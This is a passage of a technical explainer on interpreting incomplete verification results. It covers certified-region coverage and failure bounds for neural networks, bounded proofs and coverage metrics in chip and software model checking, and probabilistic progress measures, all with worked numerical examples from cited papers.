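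This happens because nearly all the volume of such a cube lies close to its surface. Shrinking the sides by 1% leaves 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the volume. A random image from the cube almost certainly has at least one pixel altered by nearly the maximum amount. A volume figure for an image classifier in effect describes those images, and it helps estimate failures only if the images in actual use look like them.

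### How often a new image falls inside

A more practical measure is the percentage of unseen images that fall in the certified region. Verifiers usually certify neighbourhoods of the training images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, these neighbourhoods cover 0% of the 10,000 test images.

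Their example shows why, using a test image of the digit 1 and its closest training image. Altering the training image by 0.2 per pixel is enough to make the network classify it as an 8, so no verifier can certify a neighbourhood of that radius around it. But the test image is further than that from the training image, because two people's handwriting differs a lot at the pixels where one stroke has ink and the other does not. Even if a verifier certified the largest possible neighbourhood around every training image, a new person's handwriting could still fall outside all of them.

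Geng and colleagues define regions of inputs by which ReLU units in the network are on or off. Images of the same digit tend to switch the same units on and off. The pattern for a digit requires a unit to be on if it is on for at least 99% of that digit's training images, and off if it is on for at most 1%. The other units are left free. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the network labels every input matching the pattern as that digit. The region can be large and irregular, and it may contain images that are far apart pixel by pixel.

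How much a pattern covers depends on the threshold. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives these totals:

| Threshold | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

At the 100% threshold, almost every test image follows its digit's pattern, but 20 images of other digits also follow the pattern for 0. Unless the network classifies all 20 as zeros, the property is false for that pattern. The property is easier to prove for stricter patterns, but they cover fewer images. Geng and colleagues report that verifiable patterns cover up to 84% of the test images. That figure matches the share for the digit 1 at the 99% threshold (959 of 1,135). The share for all ten digits together at that threshold is 78%.

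Because the region is defined by the network's own behaviour, the proof shows only that the network will answer "2", not that the image is a 2. Four test images that follow the 99% pattern for 2 are other digits, so if a verifier has proved that pattern, it has proved that the network misclassifies them. A correct postcondition for handwriting would have to refer to the digit the writer meant.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) requires a pattern to cover a significant amount of a class's data before it can be used as a specification. Where a pattern for the whole class cannot be verified, the paper proposes combining it with a neighbourhood of a particular image. This makes the proof easier, because the pattern fixes many units in advance, but it also shrinks the region to inputs near that image.

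### From coverage to a bound on failure

An engineer who knows how often the system is inside the certified region can bound how often it fails. Let P be the operating distribution, and let "failure" mean that the output breaks the property. The system never fails on a certified input and always fails on a refuted one. The set of failures therefore contains the refuted region and lies within the uncertified remainder, so

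P(refuted) ≤ P(failure) ≤ 1 − P(certified).

For the braking controller, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.7, or 30% of operating time. Someone who read only "95% verified" might have expected 5%. If the verifier also proves that the controller always fails at gaps below 1 metre, and the car spends 2% of its time there, the failure rate lies between 2% and 30%. The difference between the bounds is the probability of an undecided input, so more verification shrinks it by lowering the upper bound or raising the lower one. A single counterexample on a continuous range does not raise the lower bound, because any one value has probability zero.

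The upper bound is usually far too pessimistic, since it treats every undecided input as a failure. Testing can bring it down. Suppose the remainder has probability 0.02 and engineers run 3,000 tests drawn from it at random, in the proportions in which its inputs occur in use, and all of them pass. By the 3/N rule that also applied to PREMAP's sampled volumes, the system fails on at most about 0.001 of the remainder, with 95% confidence. The overall failure rate is then at most

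0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Without the proof, 3,000 passing tests drawn from ordinary use would support a bound of only 10⁻³, and reaching 2 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 150,000 tests, fifty times as many.

That saving depends on being able to create inputs from the remainder on demand, for instance by starting every simulated drive in a queue. If engineers have to wait for such inputs to turn up in ordinary use, they will go through about 150,000 inputs to collect 3,000. They still avoid running and judging the other 147,000, which matters if each test takes an hour on a track.

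Engineers also need evidence for the 0.02. If they check 10,000 independent inputs from real use against the certified region and 200 fall outside it, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.2%. Each of the two limits can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined bound of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ holds with at least 90% confidence.

Bounding a failure rate takes few samples when every test passes, but measuring a rate that is not close to zero takes far more. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) calculate that the standard formula requires more than 55 million samples to decide whether a rate is below 10%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. On a large image classifier, that takes over 1,083 hours of graphics-processor time. Their tool, PROVERO, replaces the single estimate with hypothesis tests that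 usually need fewer samples.

A reliability estimate can also divide the remainder into cells and weight each cell by use. Suppose the car spends 20% of its time at gaps of 5 to 10 metres, where 3,000 tests have passed, and 10% below 5 metres, where only 300 have. The failure rates in the two cells are at most 0.001 and 0.01. With the certified cell contributing nothing, the total is at most

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0012.

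The closest gaps contribute five sixths of this bound, even though the car spends the least time there, so the next tests belong in that cell.

### When the inputs change

All these bounds assume that the operating distribution stays the same. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the operating distribution shifts by a total variation distance of t, the probability of failure can rise by at most t, so the bound becomes 1 − P(certified) + t. If the car moves to a more congested city and spends 45% of its time in queues, up from 30%, the bound on the controller's failure rate rises from 30% to 45%.

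Distribution shift weakens bounds based on testing much more. A shift of 0.01 raises a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.01, roughly five hundred times higher. This is the worst case, in which all the shifted probability goes to inputs on which the system fails, but passing tests under the old distribution can't rule it out.

Small changes in many inputs also add up. Suppose each input independently follows a bell curve and every average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, as pixel values might when a camera's exposure changes slightly. With five inputs, the total variation distance is about 0.09. With 784 inputs, it is about 0.84, which makes the bound almost useless even though a person might not notice the difference in the pictures.

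The engineers don't have to rely on that formula, because a proof holds for every input in its region no matter how often the input occurs. They only need to update the share of inputs that fall outside the certified region, which the deployed system can count without anyone judging whether its outputs were right. If that share rises from 2% to 3%, the failure rate is at most 3%. Restoring the much lower bound from testing requires new tests under the new conditions.

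### When someone chooses the inputs

It doesn't matter how rare a failing input is in normal use if an attacker can choose it. The system with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ may fail every time the attacker uses it. The inequality still holds for the attacker's distribution, but the upper bound is 1 if that distribution puts all its weight on the remainder, as it can.

Baluta and colleagues accept that an adversary "would exploit the weakest link" but still argue for measuring how common the bad inputs are. They compare two classifiers around the same image. The first classifier's nearest misclassified input is further from the image, but it misclassifies more of the inputs around the image. The second is the better choice for a defence called randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote. They also found that how much an image can be altered before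 bad inputs stop being extremely rare correlates strongly with how much known attacks need to alter it. This correlation is useful for comparing networks, but attacks keep changing, and it doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

Certified accuracy suits this situation better if the attacker can alter a photograph but cannot choose which one. With the first network in the table, at least 66.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images are safe from any alteration of up to 2/255. An attacker who can also choose the photograph will pick one that is not certified.

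### When the system acts many times

A controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, so a small chance of being outside the certified region at each step can become a large chance over a whole journey. If the probability is 0.1% at each step, the probability of being outside the region at least once is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities (the union bound). That sum is 10% after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 100%, and the bound is uninformative because no probability can be higher than that.

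If steps were independent, the car would leave the certified region at least once in 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Steps are not independent, so the real probability could be much lower. For example, if all the uncertified steps fell in one journey in a thousand, it would be 0.1%. The time average is 99.9% in both cases, so an engineer who needs a figure per journey has to look at whole journeys.

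Testing the unverified remainder only delays the point at which the failure bound becomes uninformative. If the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per step, the sum over steps reaches 100% after 50,000 steps, which takes 83 minutes for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

Proving a safety certificate, as in the cersyve benchmark, avoids the sum because a system that starts in the certified region provably stays there. It can fail only if it starts outside that region. If the probability of that is 0.1%, the probability of failure is at most 0.1% for the whole run, however long it lasts. The proof needs a model of how the car and its surroundings respond, and it holds only as far as that model is right.

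### Computing the probability directly

Some verifiers take a probability distribution over inputs and return bounds on the probability of failure. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) describe one called PV in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. PV splits the input space and adds up the probability of the parts it has decided. Its bounds hold with certainty, unlike those from sampling. If every input is equally likely, which is rare in practice, the task reduces to the violation-counting problem of Marzari and colleagues.

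*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, a common model of sensor noise. This makes the probability of a box easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of the probabilities for the separate inputs. A box that extends one standard deviation either side of the average holds 68% of the probability with one input but only 15% with five. The algorithm always works next on the undecided box with the highest probability. It estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs from sampled points and splits the box along it. The sampling only guides the splitting, and a sound verifier decides each box.

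The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. This is the coverage inequality again, now measured under the operating distribution. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the two bounds were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart, and computing them took between 47 and 386 seconds. Li and colleagues bounded one network's failure probability between 2.8% and 7.7%, so it fails at least 2.8% of the time. For another network, the bounds were 0% and 1.5%.

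The algorithm stopped when no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, so an undecided share of 7.6% must consist of at least 7,600 boxes. The number of boxes grows with the number of inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65% across four cases.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether units inside the network are on or off, which works better when there are many inputs. Each question is whether the network keeps the required output with at least 95% probability when Gaussian noise is added to a given input. On a set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, the better version of the method settled 57% of the questions within two minutes each, while PV settled 7%. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, PV settled 92% and BaB-prob settled 48%.

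Those success rates are the share of questions the method answered, whether the answer was yes or no, so "57%" here is not a probability of safe behaviour. The method is sound and complete in theory, but Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities by random sampling because exact calculation takes too long. For nearly all the problems, they report a confidence above 99.99% in the answer. The distribution in each question covers only noise around one chosen input, not which inputs the network will receive.

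### Knowing the operating distribution

For one input, such as the gap in front of a car, engineers can record real driving and draw a histogram. With ten intervals per input, five inputs need 100,000 cells, and most will stay empty in any recording of practical length. Images have far too many inputs for a histogram. A method that needs a formula for the distribution therefore has to assume one, and its bounds are only as accurate as that assumption. Li and colleagues' percentages for ACAS Xu are correct for Gaussian inputs with the averages and spreads they chose, but nobody has shown that aircraft encounters are distributed that way.

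The coverage inequality requires much less. Engineers can estimate P(certified) by counting how many representative inputs fall inside the certified region. But the sample must include the conditions that matter. If it contains N independent inputs and none from some situation, such as a road covered in wet leaves, that situation may still have a probability of up to about 3/N. Engineers would need about three million independent inputs, with none from that situation, to show that it makes up less than one input in a million, and consecutive frames from the same drive are far from independent.

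## What can be reported when a proof is unfinished?

When a verifier runs out of time on a system that acts over many steps, it often prints only "timed out", even if it has spent hours ruling out failures. It could also report to a decision-maker how many steps from the start it has checked, or under which conditions it has proved the system safe. If the system makes random choices with known probabilities, the verifier can also report an upper bound on the probability of failure.

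### Bounded proofs in chip design

A digital chip changes state once per clock cycle, starting from a fixed reset state. A formal verification tool usually starts there too and examines every state the chip can reach in one cycle, then in two, and so on. If it stops after N cycles without finding a failure, the engineers have a bounded proof that no sequence of inputs makes the chip fail within N cycles of reset. A simulation test usually runs for far more cycles but follows only one sequence of inputs. In *sign off with bounded formal verification proofs*, engineers from Samsung and the verification company Oski Technology complain that commercial tools label bounded proofs "inconclusive", which makes the proofs look worthless.

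Some bounded proofs provide almost no assurance. Suppose a chip contains a 16-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 every cycle. After 65,536 cycles it returns to 0, and a design error makes the chip lose a packet. A proof covering the first 50 cycles is correct, and so is one covering the first 65,535, but neither rules out the failure. A chip running at 1 gigahertz would fail about 66 microseconds after reset. An engineer who had a proof of 60,000 cycles and called the job 92% done would not have checked what happens when the counter returns to 0.

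### The required proof depth

If everything a design can do appears within its first N cycles, a bounded proof of N cycles is as good as a full one. Engineers therefore estimate a required proof depth, the number of cycles it takes to reach every kind of behaviour that could matter. They name a situation, such as "the queue is full", and have the tool find the shortest run that reaches it.

Singhal (2015), in *Oski on how to do signoff with bounded (incomplete) formal proofs*, sets the required depth of a bounded proof to the largest of three estimates. The first is how long data takes to travel from input to output. The second is how long it takes to fill the queues, roll over the counters and visit every state of the control logic. The third covers unusual combinations, such as a queue filling up because the output is blocked. If the estimates are 13, 21 and 18 cycles, the required depth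 is 21. Singhal finds that the required depth is usually between 10 and 50 cycles, although one customer's design needed 200.

The Samsung and Oski engineers applied this to the crossbar of the OpenSPARC T1 processor, which connects eight processor cores to a shared cache and has over 30,000 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells). Data takes 4 cycles to pass through the crossbar. Each destination can store 18 requests, and filling the last slot takes 17 more cycles, for a total of 21. Stalls and requests that occupy two slots raised the total to 23, and the engineers added one cycle as a margin.

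The estimate depends on the engineers thinking of the right situations, so they also look for signs that it is too low. They check whether the proof reaches all of the code within the chosen depth, and at what depths the tool found failures during development. On a second design, an on-chip network, the first failure appeared at 17 cycles, eleven more at 18, one at 19 and none after that. The proof had reached all of the code by cycle 20. The engineers required 29 cycles because the deepest situation on their list took that many to reach, although both checks suggested that 20 would be enough. The proof got to 31.

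The estimate can still be wrong. The engineers describe a design in which one unit can send requests only every fourth cycle, so a failure might first appear one cycle after the tool stops. In another project, a simulation exposed a condition they had overlooked, and they had to redo the analysis.

### Bringing deep states within reach

On the crossbar, the tool took 2,008 seconds to check 12 cycles and 9,112 seconds to check 13. Extrapolating from this growth, the engineers estimated that 24 cycles would take 991 days.

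An abstraction model replaces part of a design with something simpler that can do everything the original can, and more. It can reduce the 16-bit counter to three values: 0, 1 and "2 or more". From "2 or more", the counter can stay there or return to 0. It can therefore return to 0 on the third cycle, and the lost packet shows up after 3 cycles instead of 65,536.

Every run of the real counter is still possible in the model, so the simplification can't hide a failure, but it can create false ones. If the chip needs ten cycles after reset to get ready, the model's counter may return to 0 during that time, which the real counter never does. An engineer has to check whether the real design could produce each failure.

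The engineers also have to estimate the required depth again for the simplified design before they rely on a passing result. Three cycles take the simplified counter through every change it can make, but the rest of the chip may need longer. For the crossbar, they first narrowed the data paths, which let the tool reach 16 cycles in about seven hours. Then they let the counters that track a queue's first and last entries start at any value, as long as both started at the same one. The last storage slot could then be in use almost immediately, so the required depth fell to 9 cycles, which the tool reached in 149 seconds.

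In software, a completeness threshold is a size or depth at which a bounded proof becomes complete. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) gives an example with two sizes, s and n, where checking s = 2 covers every value of s. A proof for s = 2 and n up to 10 therefore holds for every s, but only for n up to 10. It is faster than a proof that tries both sizes up to 10, and it guarantees more.

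### When engineers accept a bounded proof

*"Bounded Proof" sign-off with formal coverage*, by Anand, Chen and colleagues at Intel and the tool maker Mentor, describes two such decisions. In the first, the team checked that a packet-processing design delivers one data field unchanged. Data took 15 cycles to pass through the design. The team had shortened a queue from 16 slots to 4, and wanted to see at least five packets come out so that the mechanism for tracking free slots went through all its changes. That took 21 cycles. The team added one cycle as a margin, for a target of 22, and the tool reached 28 cycles.

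They then measured how much of the code the proof had exercised within that depth and found that it was 99%. The missing 1% led them to a mistake in their set-up. They had let the queue's position counters start at any value, but an internal reset in the second cycle set them to 0. The reset disabled the abstraction that was supposed to make deep states reachable in fewer cycles, although the tool still reported 28 cycles. After they corrected this, the proof exercised every reachable item.

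The second check was that the design never overwrites a memory address before reading it. Filling 80 addresses at two packets per cycle takes 40 cycles. Adding 23 cycles for data to pass through and one as a margin gave a required depth of 64 cycles, and the tool reached 80 in 12 hours. Anand and colleagues accepted the proof on the grounds that it had exercised 3,573 code items within that bound, but their results table gives 3,547. Four more items were reachable only after more than 80 cycles, and the team waived them (recorded a decision to leave them uncovered) because they belonged to logic this check did not target. The tool reached no verdict on the remaining 22, and the paper gives no reason for accepting those.

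### A condition in place of "timed out"

A software model checker explores the states a program can reach, each made up of the current line and the values of the variables. It keeps a waiting list of states it has reached but not yet explored further. When an ordinary tool runs out of time, it discards this list. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) instead uses the list to write a condition under which the program is proved safe.

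For each state still on the list, the tool adds to its condition a clause that the program is not in that state. The program provably meets its specification as long as it never violates the condition. If the list is empty and the tool has found no bug, the condition is "true" and the proof is complete. The user can set limits, for instance on how often a loop may repeat. When the tool hits a limit, it adds a clause for the part it is skipping and continues elsewhere.

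A second tool can take the condition as its input and check only what the first one left open. In one example, a program has two branches:

- Branch A counts i up to 1,000,000 in a loop, then checks that i is at least 1,000,000.
- Branch B sets x = 5, y = 6 and r = x × y, then checks that r is at least x.

The first tool works with inequalities. It proves branch A without stepping through the loop, since the loop can end only when i has reached a million. But it can't handle the product of two variables, so it returns the condition "when the program is at line 13, r ≥ x". The second tool tracks actual numbers, so on its own it would have to step through the loop a million times. Given the condition, it skips branch A, computes that 30 is at least 5, and completes the proof.

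Beyer and colleagues tried this on 24 programs with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The number-tracking analysis alone solved none of them, and the inequality-based analysis alone solved three. Running one after the other without passing on the condition also solved three. When the first analysis passed its condition to the second, the pair solved 22, and the total time fell from about 19,000 seconds to 3,600.

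A condition with thousands of clauses is hard to read. In *Model Checker Execution Reports*, Castaño, Braberman and colleagues (2016) instead show the user sample runs. Some runs end at a point from which every continuation has been checked, and others end where the checking stopped. One of their examples tests a function that finds the smallest number in a list of either 1 or 20 entries, with a limit of three repetitions per loop. The tool checks the short list completely. For the long list, it stops while the program is still filling in the entries, before the program calls the function. A user who read only "no failure within three repetitions" could easily miss that the function was never checked on the long list.

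### How much of the code has the proof covered?

Software testers often report statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. In *Verification Coverage*, Castaño, Braberman and colleagues (2017) adapt this measure to unfinished proofs and warn that the obvious version goes wrong in two ways.

In the first example, a program runs a loop a million times and then reaches a check that always fails. A tool that steps through the loop may time out before reaching the check. If the tool counts every statement it has visited as covered, most of this short program looks covered, even though its only possible run ends in failure.

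In the second example, a program contains a block that runs only if x × x is negative, which never happens (ignoring overflow). A tool that can't analyze multiplication treats the block as reachable and counts its statements as covered. Adding such dead code can inflate the coverage figure as much as one likes.

Castaño and colleagues therefore count a statement as covered only if some run of the program meets all of these requirements:

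1. The run reaches the end of the program.
2. It does not violate the safety property.
3. It passes through the statement during an opening stretch that the tool has analysed.

The first program now scores 0% because its only run breaks the second requirement. In the second program, no run enters the dead block, so its statements never count toward the numerator but stay in the denominator. Even a complete proof of a program with dead code therefore scores below 100%.

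One safe run is enough to cover a statement. If a line divides a by b, a run with b = 2 covers it, even if the tool has never examined a run with b = 0. The coverage figure therefore does not bound how often the program fails.

Computing it exactly often took several times as long as the original verification attempt, so Castaño and colleagues instead computed a lower bound by generating up to ten complete runs in about 15 minutes. They tried this on 25 attempts that had timed out. Their improved search gave a lower bound for 16 (one of them zero), nothing for five, and a bug for the other four. The table compares their lower bound with the number of lines the original tool had visited, which is an upper bound. "BUG" in a name marks a program with a known fault.

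| Program | Lines | Visited by the tool | Covered, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| token_ring.06 | 480 | 415 (86%) | 403 (84%) |
| token_ring.09.BUG | 660 | 582 (88%) | 458 (69%) |
| pktcdvd.BUG | 6,925 | 4,660 (67%) | 857 (12%) |

For the first program, the two bounds nearly agree. The second has at least 69% coverage under the strict definition but contains a bug. For the third, counting visited lines may overstate coverage by a factor of five.

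The original 15-minute attempt had found nothing in the four programs where the search exposed the bug. Two of these programs are device drivers. The search found the bug in farsync (5,700 lines) in 218 seconds and in synclink_gt (11,780 lines) in 14 seconds. This is probably because the search heads for the end of the program as quickly as possible, while the original attempt spent its time elsewhere. An engineer with an unfinished proof may therefore learn more from measuring its coverage than from running the same verifier for longer.

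### Progress as a probability

When a program makes random choices, such as how long to wait before resending a message, a model checker can report a number that bounds the chance of failure. *Measuring Progress of Probabilistic LTL Model Checking* (Cormie-Bowins and van Breugel, 2012) builds on one such number, a progress measure that van Breugel had introduced with Xin Zhang. The measure is the total probability of all runs that are certain to have the required property, whatever the unexplored part of the program does.

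Consider a program with four states. From A it goes to B or C with probability ½ each, and from B it goes back to A or on to D with probability ½ each. Once in C or D, it stays there. The requirement is that some property hold in every state the program visits. Suppose the tool has explored only the steps from A to B, from B to D and from D to itself. A run stays within the explored part with probability ½ × ½, so progress is ¼. If the tool also explores the step from B back to A, the program may go round that loop any number of times before it reaches D, and progress rises to

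¼ + (¼)² + (¼)³ + … = ⅓.

Once the tool has explored all six steps and found the property in every state, progress is 1.

Progress is never higher than the true probability that the property holds, because the tool treats everything unexplored as a failure. If progress is 0.9999 when the tool runs out of memory, a run of the program violates the property with probability at most 0.0001. This is the earlier bound on failure probability, applied to runs instead of inputs.

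The bound also requires the probabilities in the model to be right. If the tool skips a branch because the model gives it a probability of 0.0001, but the program takes that branch once in 100 runs, the bound is a hundred times too low. Every choice must also have a probability. A random number generator provides one, but a user or an attacker who picks the next input does not.

In *Of Cores*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) extend the idea to systems in which someone also makes decisions. They look for a "core", a set of states that the system leaves with probability below some small ε, even if every decision is the worst possible. In their model of a flight, cosmic radiation corrupts the computer's memory with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and triggers a complicated recovery procedure. The tool can leave the procedure unexplored and assume it ends in a crash, which changes the result by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

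This stops working for a system that can keep returning to all of its states forever. The system may eventually reach even a rarely visited state, so the tool can't ignore any state and still guarantee anything about an endless run. For such systems, Křetínský and Meggendorfer compute a core for a stated number of steps, and a report has to give that number along with the probability.

### What a decision-maker can do with each

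An operator can sometimes restart a system often enough to keep every run within the depth that a bounded proof covers. If a device returns to its reset state every 20 cycles and the proof covers 31, the proof covers everything the device will do. Few systems can restart that often, so a bounded proof usually needs an added argument that longer runs produce no new behavior.

A condition shows where the evidence is missing. Engineers can give the unproven part to another tool or to testers, or have the running system check the condition and switch to a backup when it is about to be violated. Only the runtime check needs a condition that is quick to evaluate.

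An operator can use a probability directly in a risk estimate. If a program runs 10,000 times a day and the probability of a violation is at most 0.0001 per run, the operator should expect no more than one violation a day on average, and can decide whether that is acceptable. But the operator can't tell from the probability alone which runs to avoid.

### Neural controllers that act over time

Bounded proofs also work for neural controllers, but it is usually harder to determine how many steps they must cover. Chip engineers work this out from the queues and counters in the design. A trained network has no such parts, and its inputs are often continuous, so there may be no number of steps after which no new behavior appears. Covering more steps also takes more computation, because the verifier has to consider the network once for every step.

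Amir, Schapira and Katz had built a tool that could find failures within k steps but could not rule them out in longer runs. Their second version, described in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses k-induction. This method combines a proof that no failure occurs within the first k steps with a proof that k consecutive safe steps, starting from any state, are never followed by an unsafe one. Together, the two proofs rule out failure in runs of any length. They used the method to prove properties of networks that control internet traffic, video streaming and the allocation of computing resources.

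The second proof can fail because of a state that the real system never reaches, and the verifier then has to try a larger k. It can also fail because the property is too simple. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) tried k-induction on a spacecraft-docking controller with properties such as "the distance to the target decreases". Close to the target, the spacecraft has to make elaborate manoeuvres that violate these properties, and the resulting counterexamples made the method impractical.

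Another approach computes the set of all states the system could be in after each step. The errors in this set build up, as Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert*, so it cannot give a guarantee without a time limit. Their own case study avoids the problem with a property that needs only one step. A network chooses a patient's dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours, and the drug's concentration must never exceed a safe maximum. The property is

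current concentration + peak rise from the new dose ≤ safe maximum.

If the maximum is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the next dose may add at most 8. A neural-network verifier checks that the network never exceeds this limit when the concentration starts at or below the maximum. A separate proof shows that the concentration is then still within the maximum when the next dose is due, so the same argument applies to every later dose.

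The result holds under certain conditions rather than up to a certain depth. The patient must start below the maximum and process the drug as the simplified model assumes, and doses must be far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The result covers only overdose, so a controller that never gave any drug would pass.

Probabilities can also be reported. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller together with a second network, whose values give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the system reaches its goal before it enters an unsafe state. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives similar bounds for a fixed or unlimited number of steps. Like the progress measure, the bounds in both papers depend on assumed probabilities, which here come from a model of the random disturbances.

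## How do chip designers decide that verification has covered enough?

A proof can hold for every input and for runs of any length and still leave most of a chip unchecked. Suppose engineers prove that a lift controller never opens the doors between floors. The proof would still hold if the circuit that chooses the next floor were wrong in every case. Chip designers therefore also ask which parts of the design could be wrong without violating any of the proved properties. They then measure coverage as a share of the design, counted in lines of code, registers or wires.

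### Coverage in simulation

Engineers verify chips mostly by simulation, running a software model of the design on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that these tests have run. In an example from *End-to-End Formal using Abstractions to Maximize Coverage*, by Aggarwal, Chu and colleagues, an output takes the value d1 if a and b are both 1 or if c is 1, and d2 otherwise. A test with c = 1 runs only the line for d1, so line coverage is 50%. A second test with a, b and c all at 0 brings it to 100%. Coverage rises even if nobody checks whether the output is correct.

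Aggarwal and colleagues report that teams often need "100% judged line coverage" before they send a design to be manufactured. If the tool measures 99% coverage, engineers have to judge every remaining line to be redundant, left over from an older design, or equivalent to a tested line. In a design of 4,000 lines, that means 40 judgements.

Engineers list situations for the tests to reach, and functional coverage is the share of those situations that the tests have reached. In *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology for Verification Sign-off*, Li, Chen and colleagues describe an Intel circuit that responds to triggers of different priorities. One entry on their list requires several triggers to arrive at once, with a separate target for each possible number of top-priority triggers among them.

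Such a list can include only a small selection of the possible situations. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸ (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*). Engineers hope that random tests which reach every listed situation will also reach most of the situations nobody thought of.

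### Three measures for proofs

A formal tool considers every state the design can reach, so it makes little sense to ask which lines it has run. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, ask instead whether a part of the design plays a role in the success of the proof. Engineers use three measures of this, listed here from the most lenient to the strictest:

- The cone of influence of a property contains everything that feeds, directly or through other parts, into the signals the property mentions.
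- The proof core contains only the parts that a given proof needed in order to go through.
- Mutation coverage counts a part as covered if deliberately breaking it makes a property fail.

A made-up circuit for a workshop press shows how far apart they can be. Its inputs are a door sensor (1 when the door is open), a start button (1 when pressed) and a temperature sensor (1 when the motor is hot). The circuit has five lines:

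1. lock A = not door
2. lock B = not door
3. go = button and not hot
4. motor = go and lock A and lock B
5. lamp = button

The property is that the motor is off whenever the door is open. Any single simulation test runs all five lines, so code coverage is 100% after one test. If the engineers listed four situations (door open or closed, button pressed or not), that test has reached one of them, and functional coverage is 25%.

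The motor signal depends on lines 1 to 4, so the cone of influence covers 80% of the circuit, everything except the lamp.

The proof needs only lines 1 and 4. When the door is open, line 1 sets lock A to 0, and line 4 then sets the motor to 0 regardless of the values of go and lock B. The proof core therefore covers 40% of the lines.

To measure mutation coverage, a tool inverts the result of each line in turn and checks the property again. If it inverts either lock, the other still stops the motor. Inverting go or the lamp can't start the motor while the door is open. Only inverting line 4 breaks the property, so mutation coverage is 20%.

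Line 3 is in the cone but not in the core. If an engineer had typed "button or hot" by mistake, the press would start when it overheated, and the proof would still succeed. The cone of influence does not reveal this mistake because it records only that the wires are connected.

### When a design has a backup

The proof core and mutation coverage disagree because there are two locks. The proof could have used lock B instead, so lines 2 and 4 are also a core. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) define such cores formally in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*. They treat a design as a set T of constraints, each fixing how one part behaves. A subset S of T is an inductive validity core if the property still holds when the parts in S behave as designed and the others may do anything. The core is minimal if no smaller subset of S is also a core.

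A simple way to find a minimal core is to release one part at a time and try to prove the property again. If the proof succeeds, the part stays released, and otherwise it goes back. This takes a new proof for every part, whereas Ghassabani and colleagues' faster algorithm reuses the original proof. A solver proves a property by showing that a failure would contradict the design's constraints, and it can list the constraints it used to do so. The list may contain a few unnecessary parts, which would make coverage look better than it is.

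A property can have several minimal cores and therefore several coverage scores. Ghassabani (2018), in *Inductive Validity Cores*, considers these scores equally legitimate. Her thesis separates the parts in every minimal core (MUST) from those in only some (MAY). In the press example, line 4 is a MUST part and the two locks are MAY parts. A report could therefore give coverage as 20% for the MUST parts, 40% for one minimal core, or 60% for all the parts in any minimal core.

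A low mutation score can be a good sign if it results from a backup. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, propose a "degree of responsibility" that gives backups partial credit. If k other parts have to change before a part becomes indispensable, its responsibility is 1/(k + 1). With the door open, the button pressed and the motor cool, lock A becomes indispensable once lock B fails, so each lock has a responsibility of ½. A third lock would reduce each lock's responsibility to ⅓. A part with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure, which designers of fault-tolerant systems want to avoid.

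Mutation coverage also takes the most computation, because the tool has to check the properties again after every change. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (2017) reports that a measure based on inductive validity cores takes substantially less computation.

### Full coverage with a mistake in the design

Adding properties raises all three scores for the press, at different speeds:

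| Properties proved | Cone of influence | Proof core | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor is off when the door is open | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Also: the motor is off when it is hot | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Also: the lamp is on exactly when someone presses the button | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Also: the motor runs if the door is closed, the motor is cool and someone presses the button | 100% | 100% | 100% |

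The last property has the largest effect because it requires the press to do something. Both locks must work correctly for the motor to run, so breaking either one now makes a property fail.

Even so, 100% on every measure does not mean the press is safe. Suppose the designer had left the button out of line 3 and written "go = not hot". All four properties would still hold, and all three measures would still be 100%. But the press would start by itself as soon as someone closed the door, because none of the four properties requires the motor to stay off until someone presses the button.

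A wider range of mutations could have exposed the gap in the correct design. If a tool deleted "button and" from line 3, no property would fail. The faulty design already lacks those words, so the tool could not make that deletion there.

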